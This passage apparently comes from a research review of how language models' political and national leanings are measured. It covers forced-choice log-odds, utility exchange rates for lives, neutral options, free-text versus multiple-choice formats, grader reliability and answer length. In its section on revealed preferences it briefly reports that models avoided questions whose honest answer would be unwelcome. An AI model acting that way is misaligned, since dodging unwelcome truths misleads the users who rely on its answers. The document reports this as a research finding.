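Eleven of the 14 models reached coverage of at least 0.97. The exceptions were Meta's LLaMA 3 chat model, at 0.55 in English, and both versions of Mistral 7B. Mistral's base model had coverage of 0.0004, and its chat model had 0.09 in English but about 0.6 in French and Chinese. Bladon and Bent kept Mistral in the study but warned that every conclusion about it depends on coverage.

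### Which way the models lean

In English, every base model except GLM's scored between −0.73 and −0.15 on China. After post-training, the three Western models moved against China by 0.72 to 2.04. Qwen moved towards China by 3.06, GLM by 1.36 and Baichuan by 0.42, while Yi moved slightly away. Six of the seven model families thus shifted towards their maker's side.

The count of six out of seven is weak evidence by itself, because seven coin tosses would split at least that unevenly 12.5% of the time (p = 0.125). A test that also uses the size of each shift gives p = 0.032. GLM's place among the six is doubtful, because its base model may already have had some post-training. Without GLM, the count is five out of six, and six coin tosses would split at least that unevenly 22% of the time.

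"Towards the maker's side" also overstates the pattern. Of the four Chinese chat models, only Qwen clearly favours China. The chat model from Mistral, a French company, had moved away from China but did not come to favour France, on which it scored −1.46 in English.

Qwen's score, which averaged +2.91, also varied widely between opponents. The model favoured China by more than 4 log-odds against Japan, the United States and France, but by only 0.78 against Indonesia. Bladon and Bent suggest that the apparent pro-China preference is partly anti-Western. By topic, the score ranged from +0.54 on technology export controls to +4.95 on sovereignty. The two countries in each story have to be interchangeable, so the stories leave out Taiwan, Xinjiang and Hong Kong, the topics on which Chinese developers' preferences are strongest.

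The language of the prompt changed some results greatly. In French, Mistral's score on France rose from −1.46 to +0.45, but its coverage also rose from 0.09 to 0.60, so the two scores describe very different shares of its replies. In Chinese, five of the seven chat models moved towards China, but Qwen fell to +1.92. The chat models' average change did not differ significantly from that of the base models (p = 0.66). Claude translated the stories instead of a professional translator, which may have introduced other differences.

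A forced choice is an unusual way to use a chatbot, so Bladon and Bent also let each chat model write one or two sentences of reasoning before it chose. They then measured the log-odds at the point where the model wrote the letter for its choice.

| Chat model | Developer's country | Score on China, immediate choice | Score on China, after reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | France | −2.77 | −3.27 |
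| LLaMA 3 8B | United States | −0.96 | −0.52 |
| Gemma 4 8B | United States | −1.01 | −4.65 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | China | +2.91 | +0.84 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | China | +0.17 | −0.37 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | China | −0.72 | −0.38 |
| GLM 4 9B | China | −0.10 | −2.47 |

The direction is the same for every model except Baichuan, which is close to zero both times, but the sizes of the scores differ. GLM went from almost neutral to −2.47. With its reasoning replaced by a fixed neutral text, it scored only −0.32, so its own reasoning produced most of the change. For Gemma, the neutral text alone moved the score from −1.01 to −2.35.

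Probabilities can reveal more than a tally of answers when a model favours one letter. Qwen tended to choose B regardless of which country was there, so the letters it wrote gave China an average of only +0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1. Suppose a model gives B a probability of 99.9% when China is B and 99% when China's opponent is B. It will write B almost every time, so a tally will show no preference and a user would hardly ever see one. But the two log-odds for China are 6.9 and −4.6, and their mean is 1.16, or odds of about 3 to 1 in China's favour.

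### Invented countries and an instruction to be neutral

A preference for China could come from what the model has learned about China's actual disputes, or from the name alone. To separate the two, Bladon and Bent reran the test with eight invented countries. Four of the names sound Chinese (Zhaodong), English (Bretherland), Arabic (Al-Nuriyah) and Slavic (Korvachev), and the other four, such as Terluna, weren't meant to suggest any origin. Qwen rated Zhaodong highest, at +0.88, and Bretherland lowest, at −1.03. Mistral rated Bretherland highest and put Zhaodong well below neutral.

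The sound of a name is therefore enough to produce some of the effect. It probably doesn't explain all of the effect, since Zhaodong's score is less than a third of China's, although the two faced different opponents. Zhaodong is also the name of a real city in north-eastern China, so the test doesn't completely rule out the influence of knowledge about real places.

They also told Qwen to "answer as neutrally as possible regardless of countries involved". Its score on the "more justifiably" question fell from +3.09 to +1.37, or from odds of about 22 to 1 to about 4 to 1. On the "less justifiably" question it went from −3.11 to −1.99. Averaged over both questions, a little more than half of the preference remained. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues, 2025) also found that simple instructions to avoid bias had a limited effect when models judged conflicting American,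 British, Soviet and Chinese accounts of historical events.

Bladon and Bent's study used only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters so that each would fit on a single graphics card. It is not known whether the largest commercial models behave the same way.

### From choices to the value of a life

Log-odds for each pair of countries are easy to interpret, but they don't put all the countries on one scale. *Utility Engineering* builds such a scale from choices between outcomes, including saving different numbers of lives in different countries. The researchers describe two states of the world in a prompt and ask the model which one it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as the answer. They usually ask ten times with the outcomes in each order and record how often the model chooses each outcome.

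They then assign every outcome a utility, a number for how much the model seems to value it. In their model, which is named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, the utility of an outcome varies from one choice to the next around a mean μ with a variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If x has a mean utility of 1, y has 0, and both variances are 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1), or 84%. A computer searches for the means and variances that best reproduce all the recorded choices.

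To compare lives, they fit a curve for each country, in which N is the number of lives:

utility = a × log(N) + b

The exchange rate between two countries is the number of lives in one that has the same utility as one life in the other. Suppose a is 1 for both countries, and b is 2.3 for Japan and 0 for the United States. One life in Japan then has a utility of 2.3, because log(1) is 0. For N lives in the United States to have the same utility, log(N) must be 2.3, so N is about 10, which is roughly the rate the researchers found for GPT-4o. According to Arctotherium's *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, the full order ran from Nigerians, Pakistanis and Indians at the top to Germans, Britons and Americans at the bottom, with about 20 American lives equal to one Nigerian life.

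This order puts the United States, the home of GPT-4o's developer, last, so it doesn't fit Bladon and Bent's pattern of models siding with their makers. The two tests also measure different things. A model could rate the United States as usually behaving well in disputes and still rank the rescue of a Nigerian above that of an American, perhaps because sick people in Nigeria have fewer other chances of treatment.

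The large ratios also need some care, because modest changes in the fitted utilities can greatly change the exchange rate in lives, even when the order of the countries stays the same. When both curves have the same slope a, the exchange rate is exp((b1 − b2)/a). With a slope of 1, the rate doubles from about 10 to 20 if the gap b1 − b2 grows from 2.3 to 3.0. If the gap stays at 2.3 and the slope falls from 1 to 0.5, the rate rises from about 10 to about 100.

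The prompt is also ambiguous. It asks which state of the world the model would prefer, but doesn't state that choosing one group means letting the other die. A model could read the options as two pieces of good news and prefer the more surprising one. The claim that GPT-4o would sacrifice ten Americans for one Japanese person is therefore much stronger than its answers support.

### A neutral option

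This test doesn't let GPT-4o answer that it values all lives equally. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that this explained the result. They had GPT-4o compare the same 11 countries on a four-point scale, where every point favoured one side, and on a five-point scale that added the midpoint "No preference". The countries got unequal values on the four-point scale, but on the five-point scale GPT-4o chose the midpoint in every comparison, which gave all 11 countries a value of exactly 0.50.

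*Utility Engineering* partly answers this, because its forced choices still let a model express indifference. Offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o picked whichever was labeled A. When the amount was $10,000, it picked the money in both orders, and when it was $1,000, it picked the car. The researchers treat always picking A as indifference and count it as 50–50, which makes their utilities much better at predicting a model's other choices. On this reading, a model that valued all lives equally would keep choosing the same letter, and its exchange rates would be close to 1.

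The two results are thus compatible. GPT-4o's forced answers don't cancel out across countries, so they show a leaning, but GPT-4o doesn't express it when it can decline to choose. Similarly, a manager may honestly report no preference between two equally qualified applicants and still hire the local one nine times out of ten. Someone who asks GPT-4o whose life is worth more will probably be told that all lives are equal, but GPT-4o can't give that answer when a program makes it rank aid requests.

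Khan and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's values result largely from how one asks. This seems right for the exchange rates, but their experiment can't show that GPT-4o treats all countries equally in other tasks. "No preference" is a safe reply to a question about the worth of human lives, and a model could learn to give it without changing how it treats people from different countries. Khan and colleagues also tested only one model this way, and averaged its ratings instead of estimating utilities.

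Refusals raise the same problem as neutral answers. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* applies forced choices to newer models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It asks which of two countries the model trusts more to be a force for good, and which it would rather see gain influence. It presents each pair in both orders and has the model give a brief reason before it picks. Refusals count for neither side. If one model answers 100 comparisons between France and other countries and picks France in 80, while another refuses 95 and picks France in 4 of the remaining 5, both pick France in 80% of the comparisons they answer, but only the first regularly ranks countries. A study should therefore report the share of refusals and neutral answers next to the preference.

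### Stated and revealed preferences

Economists distinguish between stated preferences, which people report, and revealed preferences, which one infers from their choices. Researchers have applied the distinction to language models, often to check whether the models' choices match the principles they state. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, first ask a model a general question, such as whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. They then put it in control of a car that can avoid hitting five people by swerving into one person or, in another version, two. They found that small changes in the prompt often flipped the choice. Not every flip is an inconsistency, though, since someone who would sacrifice one person to save five may reasonably hesitate to sacrifice two.

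*Mind the Gap*, a January 2026 study by Mahajan and colleagues, shows how much such comparisons depend on the options the models are given. The study had 24 models rank 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, rather than countries. For the stated ranking, the models judged which of two values should take priority. For the revealed ranking, they chose between two actions in 3,000 dilemmas, and each choice counted as a win for the values behind it. The researchers calculated the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

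When the stated questions and the dilemmas both forced a choice, the correlation varied widely from model to model. It rose markedly when the models could also answer "Equal" or "Depends" to the stated questions, from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B. This is probably because many of the forced answers were nearly random, and a neutral option filters them out. When the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models.

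That last drop doesn't mean the models contradicted themselves, because the rankings left out neutral answers and many models gave few others. The stated part consists of 1,200 prompts (240 ordered pairs of values in five wordings). If a model gives a neutral answer to 95% of them, only 60 answers remain to rank 16 values. A country test would have the same problem with a model that almost always declined to choose. The model's ranking would rest on a few unusual pairs, and a low correlation with another test would mean very little.

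Even the dilemmas are hypothetical, since nothing happens after the model chooses. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) make this objection to Gu and colleagues' design in *AI Revealed Preferences*, and have 20 models carry out their choices. In one experiment, a model picks one of two questions and answers it. In another, it picks a shorter or longer version of the same task, such as sorting words alphabetically or inventing metaphors, and completes it. The models picked the short version more often when the task was tedious. They also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome, with odds of about 6 to 1 against picking them.

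This study handles the preference for a letter differently, by putting the options in random order and adding a term for the advantage of option A to the Bradley-Terry formula. In the worked example above, that term would be 0.68. For several models, it was large enough that one position would win at least 76% of the time between equally attractive options. More capable models had more consistent preferences, as *Utility Engineering* had also found. For choices between work tasks, however, this trend was no longer significant once the researchers excluded the models with the strongest position preferences.

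None of the tasks made a model choose between two countries. One that did might offer a model two grant applications, one for a clinic in Kenya and one for a clinic in Norway, and have it write the one it picked. The test would still have to balance the order of the options, and the stakes would be modest, since the only consequence for the model is which text it has to write.

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) retested an audit by Kerche and colleagues, who had asked GPT-4o-mini to make 20.3 million comparisons between places and concluded that it systematically favours the Global North. Trhlik and colleagues asked five models which of two countries has, for example, better "vibes" or a higher life expectancy. They posed the question either on its own or as part of writing a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video script, and let the models reason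 before choosing.

Llama 3.3 70B's choices differed significantly in 37% of comparisons between two tasks, compared with 10% when the prompt was reworded and 5% when the temperature was changed. Relative to their averages, all five models leaned more towards the Global North when they had no task and more towards the Global South when they wrote a video script. On subjective questions, Mistral, Qwen and Claude favoured the Global South overall. Most forced-choice studies ask a bare question with two options, and these results suggest that this format is not neutral.

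Trhlik and colleagues did the same with utilities for 50 outcomes, including lives saved in seven regions of the world. The overall order barely changed between tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96. The rate at which one outcome trades for another was far less stable, and for the typical pair the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest. They calculate this rate as a simple ratio of two utilities, not from curves like those in *Utility Engineering*, so the factor of 2.47 can't be applied to the ten American lives. *Utility Engineering* had found its rankings stable across seven languages, typing errors and long stretches of unrelated computer code, but none of those changes gave the model a different reason for choosing.

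## Open-ended answers compared with multiple choice

People usually ask a chatbot to explain a war or draft a speech, not to pick from four lettered options, and it replies in free text. Open-ended tests imitate such requests, so their results should be closer to what users see than those of surveys and forced choices. They are still less common, partly because lettered answers are easier to score. *Too Open for Opinion?* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 studies that use language models to simulate people. Only 11 included any free text, and only four relied mainly on it.

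### From free text to a result

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model blames China for tensions in the South China Sea. The researcher starts with tasks that users actually give models, such as writing a blog post or preparing for a debate. A model's position can change with the wording, so the researcher writes perhaps ten templates for these tasks. Sampling produces a different text each time, so the researcher collects 20 answers to each template. A stance classifier, usually another language model, then labels each of the 200 answers as agreeing that China is to blame, disagreeing, or neither.

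If 60 answers agree, 90 disagree and 50 do neither, the shares are 30%, 45% and 25%. Leaving out the last group would change the result to 40% agreeing and 60% disagreeing. It would also hide how often the model takes no side, as leaving out refusals does in forced-choice questions. The share of answers that do neither therefore belongs in the report.

People also need to label a sample of the answers, so that the researcher can check the classifier against them. Accuracy alone can mislead here. If 80% of the answers disagree, a program that labels everything "disagree" is right 80% of the time. Kappa, a common measure of agreement between labellers, corrects for this:

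kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The program's chance agreement with people is also 80%, so its kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives 1.

### The Political Compass in free text

Röttger and colleagues studied the difference between the two formats directly. They reviewed 12 earlier studies that had given the Political Compass Test to language models. Ten had used prompts meant to force the model to pick an option, and none had conclusively shown that its results would hold if the wording changed. So they gave models the test's 62 propositions and removed the constraints on answers one at a time.

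When the prompt listed the four options but did not require a choice, both versions of GPT-4 gave no usable answers. The most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, picked an option only 75.8% of the time. The researchers read 100 of the unusable answers. In 95% of them the model stressed that it could not express an opinion, but only 6% were plain refusals. Another 63% gave arguments for both sides and 22% gave arguments for one side, all of which a survey would discard.

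Some prompts put more pressure on the models by claiming that the user would lose their job, or that their grandmother would die, unless the model picked an option. This had mixed effects. The Llama 2 models followed plain instructions to choose but stopped complying when the prompt added these threats. GPT-4 almost never picked an option with any of the threats.

In the next step, the two models that complied most, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, were given ten versions of the opening question. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" but disagreed when asked for its "view". Mistral contradicted itself in this way on 14 of the 62 propositions and GPT-3.5 on 23. Both models were always in the left-wing, libertarian quarter of the test's chart, but their positions on it varied by more than the distance between Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's in 2020.

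Finally, Röttger and colleagues removed the answer options and asked for free text in ten settings, such as a podcast, a town hall meeting and a newspaper commentary. GPT-4 labelled the answers. Two of the researchers labelled 200 answers by hand and agreed on all but five, which gave a kappa of 0.93. GPT-4's labels matched theirs for 99% of Mistral's answers and all of GPT-3.5's.

On 19 propositions for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, the model agreed under most multiple-choice prompts but disagreed under most free-text prompts. None changed in the other direction. Wording still affected the free-text answers, and GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers on 13 propositions and Mistral on 10. Free-text answers were slightly more stable than multiple-choice answers, but this may partly reflect the general tendency to disagree that the researchers observed, since a model that disagreed with everything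 would never contradict itself.

These free-text prompts included an instruction to take a "clear stance" for or against the proposition, so they were not completely open. The instruction made the formats easier to compare and the answers easier to label. Only ten of the 200 hand-labelled answers were "neither", so the classifier's near-perfect score is weak evidence that it could accurately label answers from a model that was allowed to hedge.

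### Why the answers changed in one direction

The switch to free text moved answers only from agreement to disagreement, whereas noise alone should have moved some the other way too. One possible cause is agreement bias, a tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content. This would explain the change if lettered options bring out the bias and free text doesn't. The free-text format could also encourage disagreement. Of the 200 hand-labelled answers, 79% disagreed, perhaps because an opinion piece leaves more room for objections than a single letter does.

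A researcher could test this by giving the model each proposition and its opposite, such as "The rich are too highly taxed" and "The rich are not too highly taxed", in both formats. Half the difference between the two rates of agreement is the model's leaning. Half the amount by which they add up to more than 100% is its agreement bias. Here is an invented example in which every answer takes a side:

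| | Multiple choice | Free text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agrees with the proposition | 70% | 35% |
| Agrees with its opposite | 50% | 15% |
| Leaning | +10 points | +10 points |
| Agreement bias | +10 points | −25 points |

The model's leaning is the same in both formats, but someone who used only the original proposition would report that its opinion had changed, from 70% agreement to 35%. Röttger and colleagues did not run this test, but an earlier study in their review tried negated propositions on GPT-3.5 in multiple-choice form. The model scored as substantially more centrist, as one would expect if agreement bias had produced part of its original score. This evidence is weak because the study ran the negated version only once.

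Agreement bias can also be mistaken for ideology. In free text, both models' answers shifted to the right on economic questions and towards libertarian positions on social ones. Every reversal was from "agree" to "disagree", so its political direction depended on how the proposition was worded. For example, disagreeing that corporations need regulation counts as right-wing, and disagreeing that the death penalty should be an option counts as libertarian.

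Wright, Arora and colleagues (2024) ran a larger experiment in *LLM Tropes*, collecting 156,240 answers to the 62 propositions from six models. Llama 3 again agreed more when given options and disagreed more in free text, where it also refused or stayed neutral more often. The free-text prompts did not demand a clear stance, so the demand for one doesn't seem to have caused the shift. The multiple-choice prompts also asked for an explanation, which can itself change an answer.

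### When the format changes the ranking of models

In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026) found that the answer format can also change how models rank by bias. A shift that affected all models equally would matter less, since researchers could still say which model was the most biased. The study used 360 questions from BBQ, a test of social stereotypes. In one, a boy and a girl stay behind after a maths class, and the model has to say which of them is bad at maths. Half the stories contain the answer, and the rest are ambiguous, so the correct reply to those is that one can't tell.

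Three models answered every question in three formats. They chose between the two people and "unknown", with the options in all six orders. They rated statements such as "The boy is bad at math" on scales of 2 to 10 points. They also answered in free text, and a fourth model, Qwen 2.5 32B, sorted those answers into the original options. The researchers collected ten answers to every prompt.

For ambiguous stories, the bias score is how often the model names a person multiplied by how strongly those answers lean towards the stereotype. If a model names someone in 40% of its answers, and 75% of those fit the stereotype and 25% go against it, the score is 0.40 × (0.75 − 0.25), or +20%.

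| Model | Score with options | Score with rating scales | Score in free text | "Unknown" with options | "Unknown" in free text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | +16.4% | +2.8% | +1.4% | 63.5% | 97.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +15.7% | +2.5% | +7.9% | 50.1% | 80.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | +10.8% | −0.1% | +9.2% | 79.0% | 66.3% |

Mistral is the most biased of the three models on multiple-choice questions, and Gemma is the least. In free text, Gemma is the most biased and Mistral the least, so a company looking for the least biased model would choose a different one depending on the test format.

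The "unknown" columns help to explain the reversal. Mistral named someone in 36.5% of its answers with options but only 2.5% in free text. Dividing its score by these shares gives a lean of 0.45 with options (16.4/36.5) and 0.56 in free text (1.4/2.5). This means that when Mistral named a person, it picked the stereotyped one roughly 72% of the time with options and 78% in free text. The second figure rests on only about 90 answers, but there is no sign that Mistral's choices became less stereotyped. Gemma named someone more often in free text (34% against 21%) but chose the stereotyped person less often when it did (about 64% against 76%). How often a model names someone and how often it picks the stereotyped person both matter to a user, but a single score combines them.

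Rating-scale scores can also hide bias when strong ratings in opposite directions cancel out. About a quarter of Gemma's ratings on ambiguous stories strongly favoured the stereotype, but equally strong ratings in the other direction brought its score to −0.1%.

Changing the order of the options can have an effect of similar size. On questions with words like "man" and "woman" instead of names, Mistral's score ranged from +7.4% to +30.7% depending on the order. Its free-text score on the same questions was +0.1%, so a comparison using a single order could have shown a gap of about 7 points or about 31. Merzlyakova and colleagues averaged over the orders, so order alone can't explain their result. All three models are small, and larger ones may behave differently.

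### Evidence that large models are consistent

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They used GPT-4 to write over 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, including paraphrases and translations, in English, Chinese, German and Japanese. They found that large models, with 34 billion parameters or more, were relatively consistent across paraphrases, languages, related questions, and open-ended and multiple-choice formats. They also gave paraphrases and related questions to 165 people, and the models were at least as consistent on these as the people.

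Moore and colleagues suggest that model size explains why their results differ from earlier ones. This is plausible, because the free-text experiment by Röttger and colleagues used a model with 7 billion parameters and the older GPT-3.5. But the two studies also measure inconsistency differently. Röttger and colleagues count reversals, while Moore and colleagues average a distance based on the Jensen-Shannon divergence. On this measure, identical answers score 0 and a complete switch from support to opposition scores about 0.46.

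Suppose a model switches completely on 23 of 62 questions, as many as Mistral did, and answers the other 39 identically in both formats. Its average would be 23/62 × 0.46, or 0.17. Llama 3 70B averaged 0.19 across related questions on the same topic, and people averaged 0.29, so a model that reversed its answers on more than a third of the questions could count as relatively consistent. The average also ignores direction, so it can't show that all the reversals go the same way.

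Some of the study's figures measure consistency within a format rather than between formats. Yi, for example, was 27% more consistent across related questions when given options than when answering in free text. A model that supported euthanasia in every multiple-choice answer and opposed it in every essay would be perfectly consistent within each format. Moore and colleagues also compared the formats directly, and that comparison is what conflicts with the earlier results.

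The choice of questions probably matters as well, because the Political Compass consists mostly of contested claims, whereas the new dataset includes topics such as Thanksgiving and national parks. Llama 3 was more than twice as consistent on uncontroversial topics as on controversial ones. Even among controversial topics, its inconsistency ranged from 0 on women's rights to about 0.4 on euthanasia.

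Agreement bias may have made models look more consistent on the uncontroversial topics. "Yes" meant support for the topic in 94% of the uncontroversial American questions, so a model that always answered "yes" would have looked almost perfectly consistent on them. The figure was 65% for the controversial questions. Size, measure and choice of questions thus all shift the results in the same direction, and these two studies can't separate their effects. Giving both sets of questions to the same models and scoring the answers both ways would show how much each contributes.

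### Newer models and loaded words

Size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the formats still disagree in more recent and mostly larger models. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, about ten political topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. Among the seven open-weight models, multiple-choice and free-text scores had a correlation of 0.58 and fell on the same side of the political scale in 70.6% of cases. The tasks in the two formats were not always identical, so some differences may have other causes.

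The study mainly examines ideological mimicry, in which a model's stance moves towards the politics of the prompt. The researchers wrote pairs of questions that differed only in contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". On a five-point scale, answers moved by an average of 0.74 points towards the side that uses the term. When the prompt contained a political assumption, for instance that immigration strains public services, the average difference was 1.14 points.

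Contested terms had their largest effect on questions about the war in Gaza (1.10 points) and their smallest on immigration (0.28). In tests of favourability towards countries, a template that calls a military operation an "invasion" may therefore shift the model's answers towards one side.

Contested terms and assumptions affected answers in both formats. Contested terms had more effect in multiple choice for nine of the ten models, and assumptions had more effect in free text for eight. Among the downloadable models, changing the terms reversed which side the model took in 24.0% of multiple-choice pairs and 9.8% of free-text pairs.

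Agreement bias may explain part of the effect of assumptions in multiple choice. Suppose a model answers 4 out of 5, "agree", both to a statement that immigrants help the economy and to one that they strain public services. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues reverse the scale for the second statement, so the scores are 4 and 2, a two-point effect even though the model agreed both times. They therefore interpret the multiple-choice result as a difference in agreement and not purely as a change of policy stance.

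### How AI companies test free text

*Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company moved away from multiple-choice tests because they cover only a small part of everyday use. Its test has about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranges from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 Thinking grades the answers from 0 (best) to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without a good reason. OpenAI checked the grader against reference answers it had written.

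GPT-4o had a bias score of 0.107 and o3 had 0.138, while the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Even OpenAI's reference answers did not score 0, so 0 is the wrong baseline. Charged prompts, especially liberal ones, produced the most bias.

OpenAI also applied the grader to a sample of real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers show signs of political bias. That is a percentage of all answers, including those about recipes and computer code. If one answer in a hundred concerned politics, up to 1% of the political answers could show such signs.

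Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares answers to paired prompts. One prompt might ask for help arguing for a Democratic healthcare policy and the other for a Republican one. The test has 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics, with tasks such as essays, stories and jokes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades whether the two answers are similar in depth, engagement and evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score. The grader separately records refusals and whether an answer acknowledges opposing views.

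The scores for even-handedness were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4 Maverick. The comparison was not entirely equal, because Anthropic ran its own models with their usual system prompt, standing instructions that tell Claude to be even-handed, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one. This may explain some of the gap between Claude and GPT-5, but not why Claude and Gemini scored similarly.

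A paired score measures whether a model treats users on opposing sides alike, which a stance label can't measure. If the model writes an equally persuasive essay for each side, a stance classifier will record only two one-sided answers. Researchers can measure favourability towards countries in the same way by swapping the countries in a request.

Both companies used their own models as graders. Anthropic had other models repeat part of the grading, and Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on even-handedness 92% of the time. Human graders in a similar test agreed with each other only 85% of the time. Two models can agree and both be wrong, however, if they overlook the same kind of slant. Users' judgements are a useful check. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, a study by Andrew Hall, a political economist there, and two co-authors found that users overwhelmingly perceive some of the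 most popular models as left-leaning. Users may perceive bias where there is none, but they may also find answers unfair that an automated grader gave a low bias score.

### What free text costs

Scoring free-text answers adds a second model, the classifier, which makes mistakes. The classifier used by Wright and colleagues was right 87% of the time. Suppose a model defends country A in 60% of its answers and country B in 40%, and a classifier mislabels 13% of answers in each direction. The recorded shares are then 57.4% and 42.6%, so a true gap of 20 points shrinks to 14.8. Mistakes that depend on the country are worse. A classifier that labels criticism of France correctly but labels similar criticism of Venezuela as neutral fact would create a false gap. Researchers should therefore check the labels for each country separately.

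Results can also depend on which model does the labelling. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues took the middle score from three judge models. Every effect of contested terms and assumptions stayed positive with each judge alone, but the share of free-text pairs in which the terms reversed a model's side ranged from 7.8% to 20.5%, depending on the judge. In a check of 200 answers, people and the three judges placed 80.5% on the same side. Some of the disagreement between multiple choice and free text in that study may therefore be labelling error. Moore and colleagues compared their judge, Llama 3, only with two other language models (median kappa 0.7), and this comparison can't reveal mistakes that all three make.

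Hedged answers are the hardest to label. The three judges agreed on an answer's category 70% to 78% of the time for the downloadable models, but only 40% to 58% of the time for the models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The human check covered only the downloadable models, so it left out the answers on which the judges disagreed most.

Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes one source of disagreement between model graders. GPT-5 sometimes graded a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them only said that the issue was complex and that people had different views. Claude marked such pairs down because that answer hadn't done what the user asked.

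A single label can also leave out much of what an answer contains, so two answers with opposite labels may still have much in common. *D2VBench* (Hao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) lets two judge models match a free-text answer to several options at once, which suits an answer that recommends a compromise. Wright and colleagues grouped similar sentences from about 70,000 free-text answers and found 584 recurring arguments. Many of these appeared whether the prompt told the model to answer as someone on the left or on the right, even though the chosen options differed sharply.

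Free text is also harder to compare with opinion polls, because someone first has to sort it into the poll's options. Merzlyakova and colleagues did this for answers to 158 OpinionQA questions on gender. For all three models, free-text answers were further from the American public's than multiple-choice answers were. Mistral's Jensen-Shannon distance, for example, was 0.41 for multiple choice and 0.51 for free text. The paper's discussion places free text between the other two formats it tested, but in its detailed results free text is the furthest from the public on every measure.

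Rating scales came closest to the public, with distances of 0.20 to 0.30, partly because the researchers averaged the model's ratings of each option and rescaled the averages to add up to 1. Average ratings of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 become 45%, 30% and 25%, an even spread that resembles a divided public, though the model may clearly prefer the first option.

For a fair comparison, people would have to answer the same open question as the model, and the same coders would have to label both sets of answers without knowing which came from the model. Ma and colleagues point out that survey researchers have decades of experience coding people's free-text answers. But the polls behind OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA offered fixed options, so the comparison would require a new poll.

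## How answer length changes the result

Switching from multiple choice to free text usually changes the length of the answer too. A lettered answer is a single token, while an essay can run to several hundred words, so format may not be the only reason the two disagree. A model may also write one sentence, or an explanation followed by a choice, and a researcher learns something different from each of these four kinds of answer.

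### From one token to a long text

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model blames Peru or Chile for a fishing dispute. With a one-token answer, the researcher can read the probabilities of both options and detect a leaning as slight as 55% to 45%. But a one-token answer can't include a reason, a hedge or a refusal in the model's own words.

A one-sentence answer can contain a refusal and is what a user who wants a quick reply would see, but it only has room for one or two arguments. A model that writes "Chile, because it seized Peruvian boats" might have mentioned Peru's share of the blame in a longer answer.

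When a model explains first and then chooses, its answer is easy to label because it ends by naming a country. However, the explanation can affect the choice, because the model computes the probabilities for its choice from all the text before it. The model might have chosen differently if it had answered without explaining first.

A long answer shows which arguments the model includes, in what order, and how much space each one gets, but it is harder to reduce to one label. Models also differ in how much they write. In *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025), a bias benchmark with open-ended questions, most models averaged more than 300 words per answer, but Claude 4 Sonnet commonly wrote about 200.

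### What a shorter limit removes

*Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on length. The researchers asked eight models 28 contested questions, such as whether to abolish capital punishment, and changed only the length instruction, setting a limit of 50, 100, 150, 200 or 1,000 words, or no limit. Each model answered every question five times under each condition, which produced 6,645 answers, excluding refusals. A professional debater wrote about nine arguments per question, covering both sides. For each answer, Claude Haiku 4.5 recorded whether each argument was asserted, raised only to be dismissed, or left out.

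Shorter answers left out more of the listed arguments. The models asserted between 25% and 33% of them on average in answers of up to 100 words, compared with 41% to 50% in answers of 300 to 500 words. No model's average exceeded 58.4%, even with a limit of 1,000 words.

The limit in the prompt was a poor guide to how much the models wrote, as the average word counts of four of them show:

| Model | Limit of 50 | Limit of 200 | Limit of 1,000 | No limit |
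| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49 | 190 | 881 | 422 |
| Kimi K3 | 48 | 190 | 732 | 441 |
| GPT-4o | 45 | 185 | 504 | 268 |
| Grok 4 | 36 | 107 | 280 | 181 |

All eight models wrote more with a 1,000-word limit than with no limit, so they seem to treat a high limit partly as a target. At that limit, Claude asserted 8.7 percentage points more of the listed arguments than Grok. Most of this gap disappeared when Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan compared answers of similar length, so it seems to come mostly from length rather than a difference in open-mindedness.

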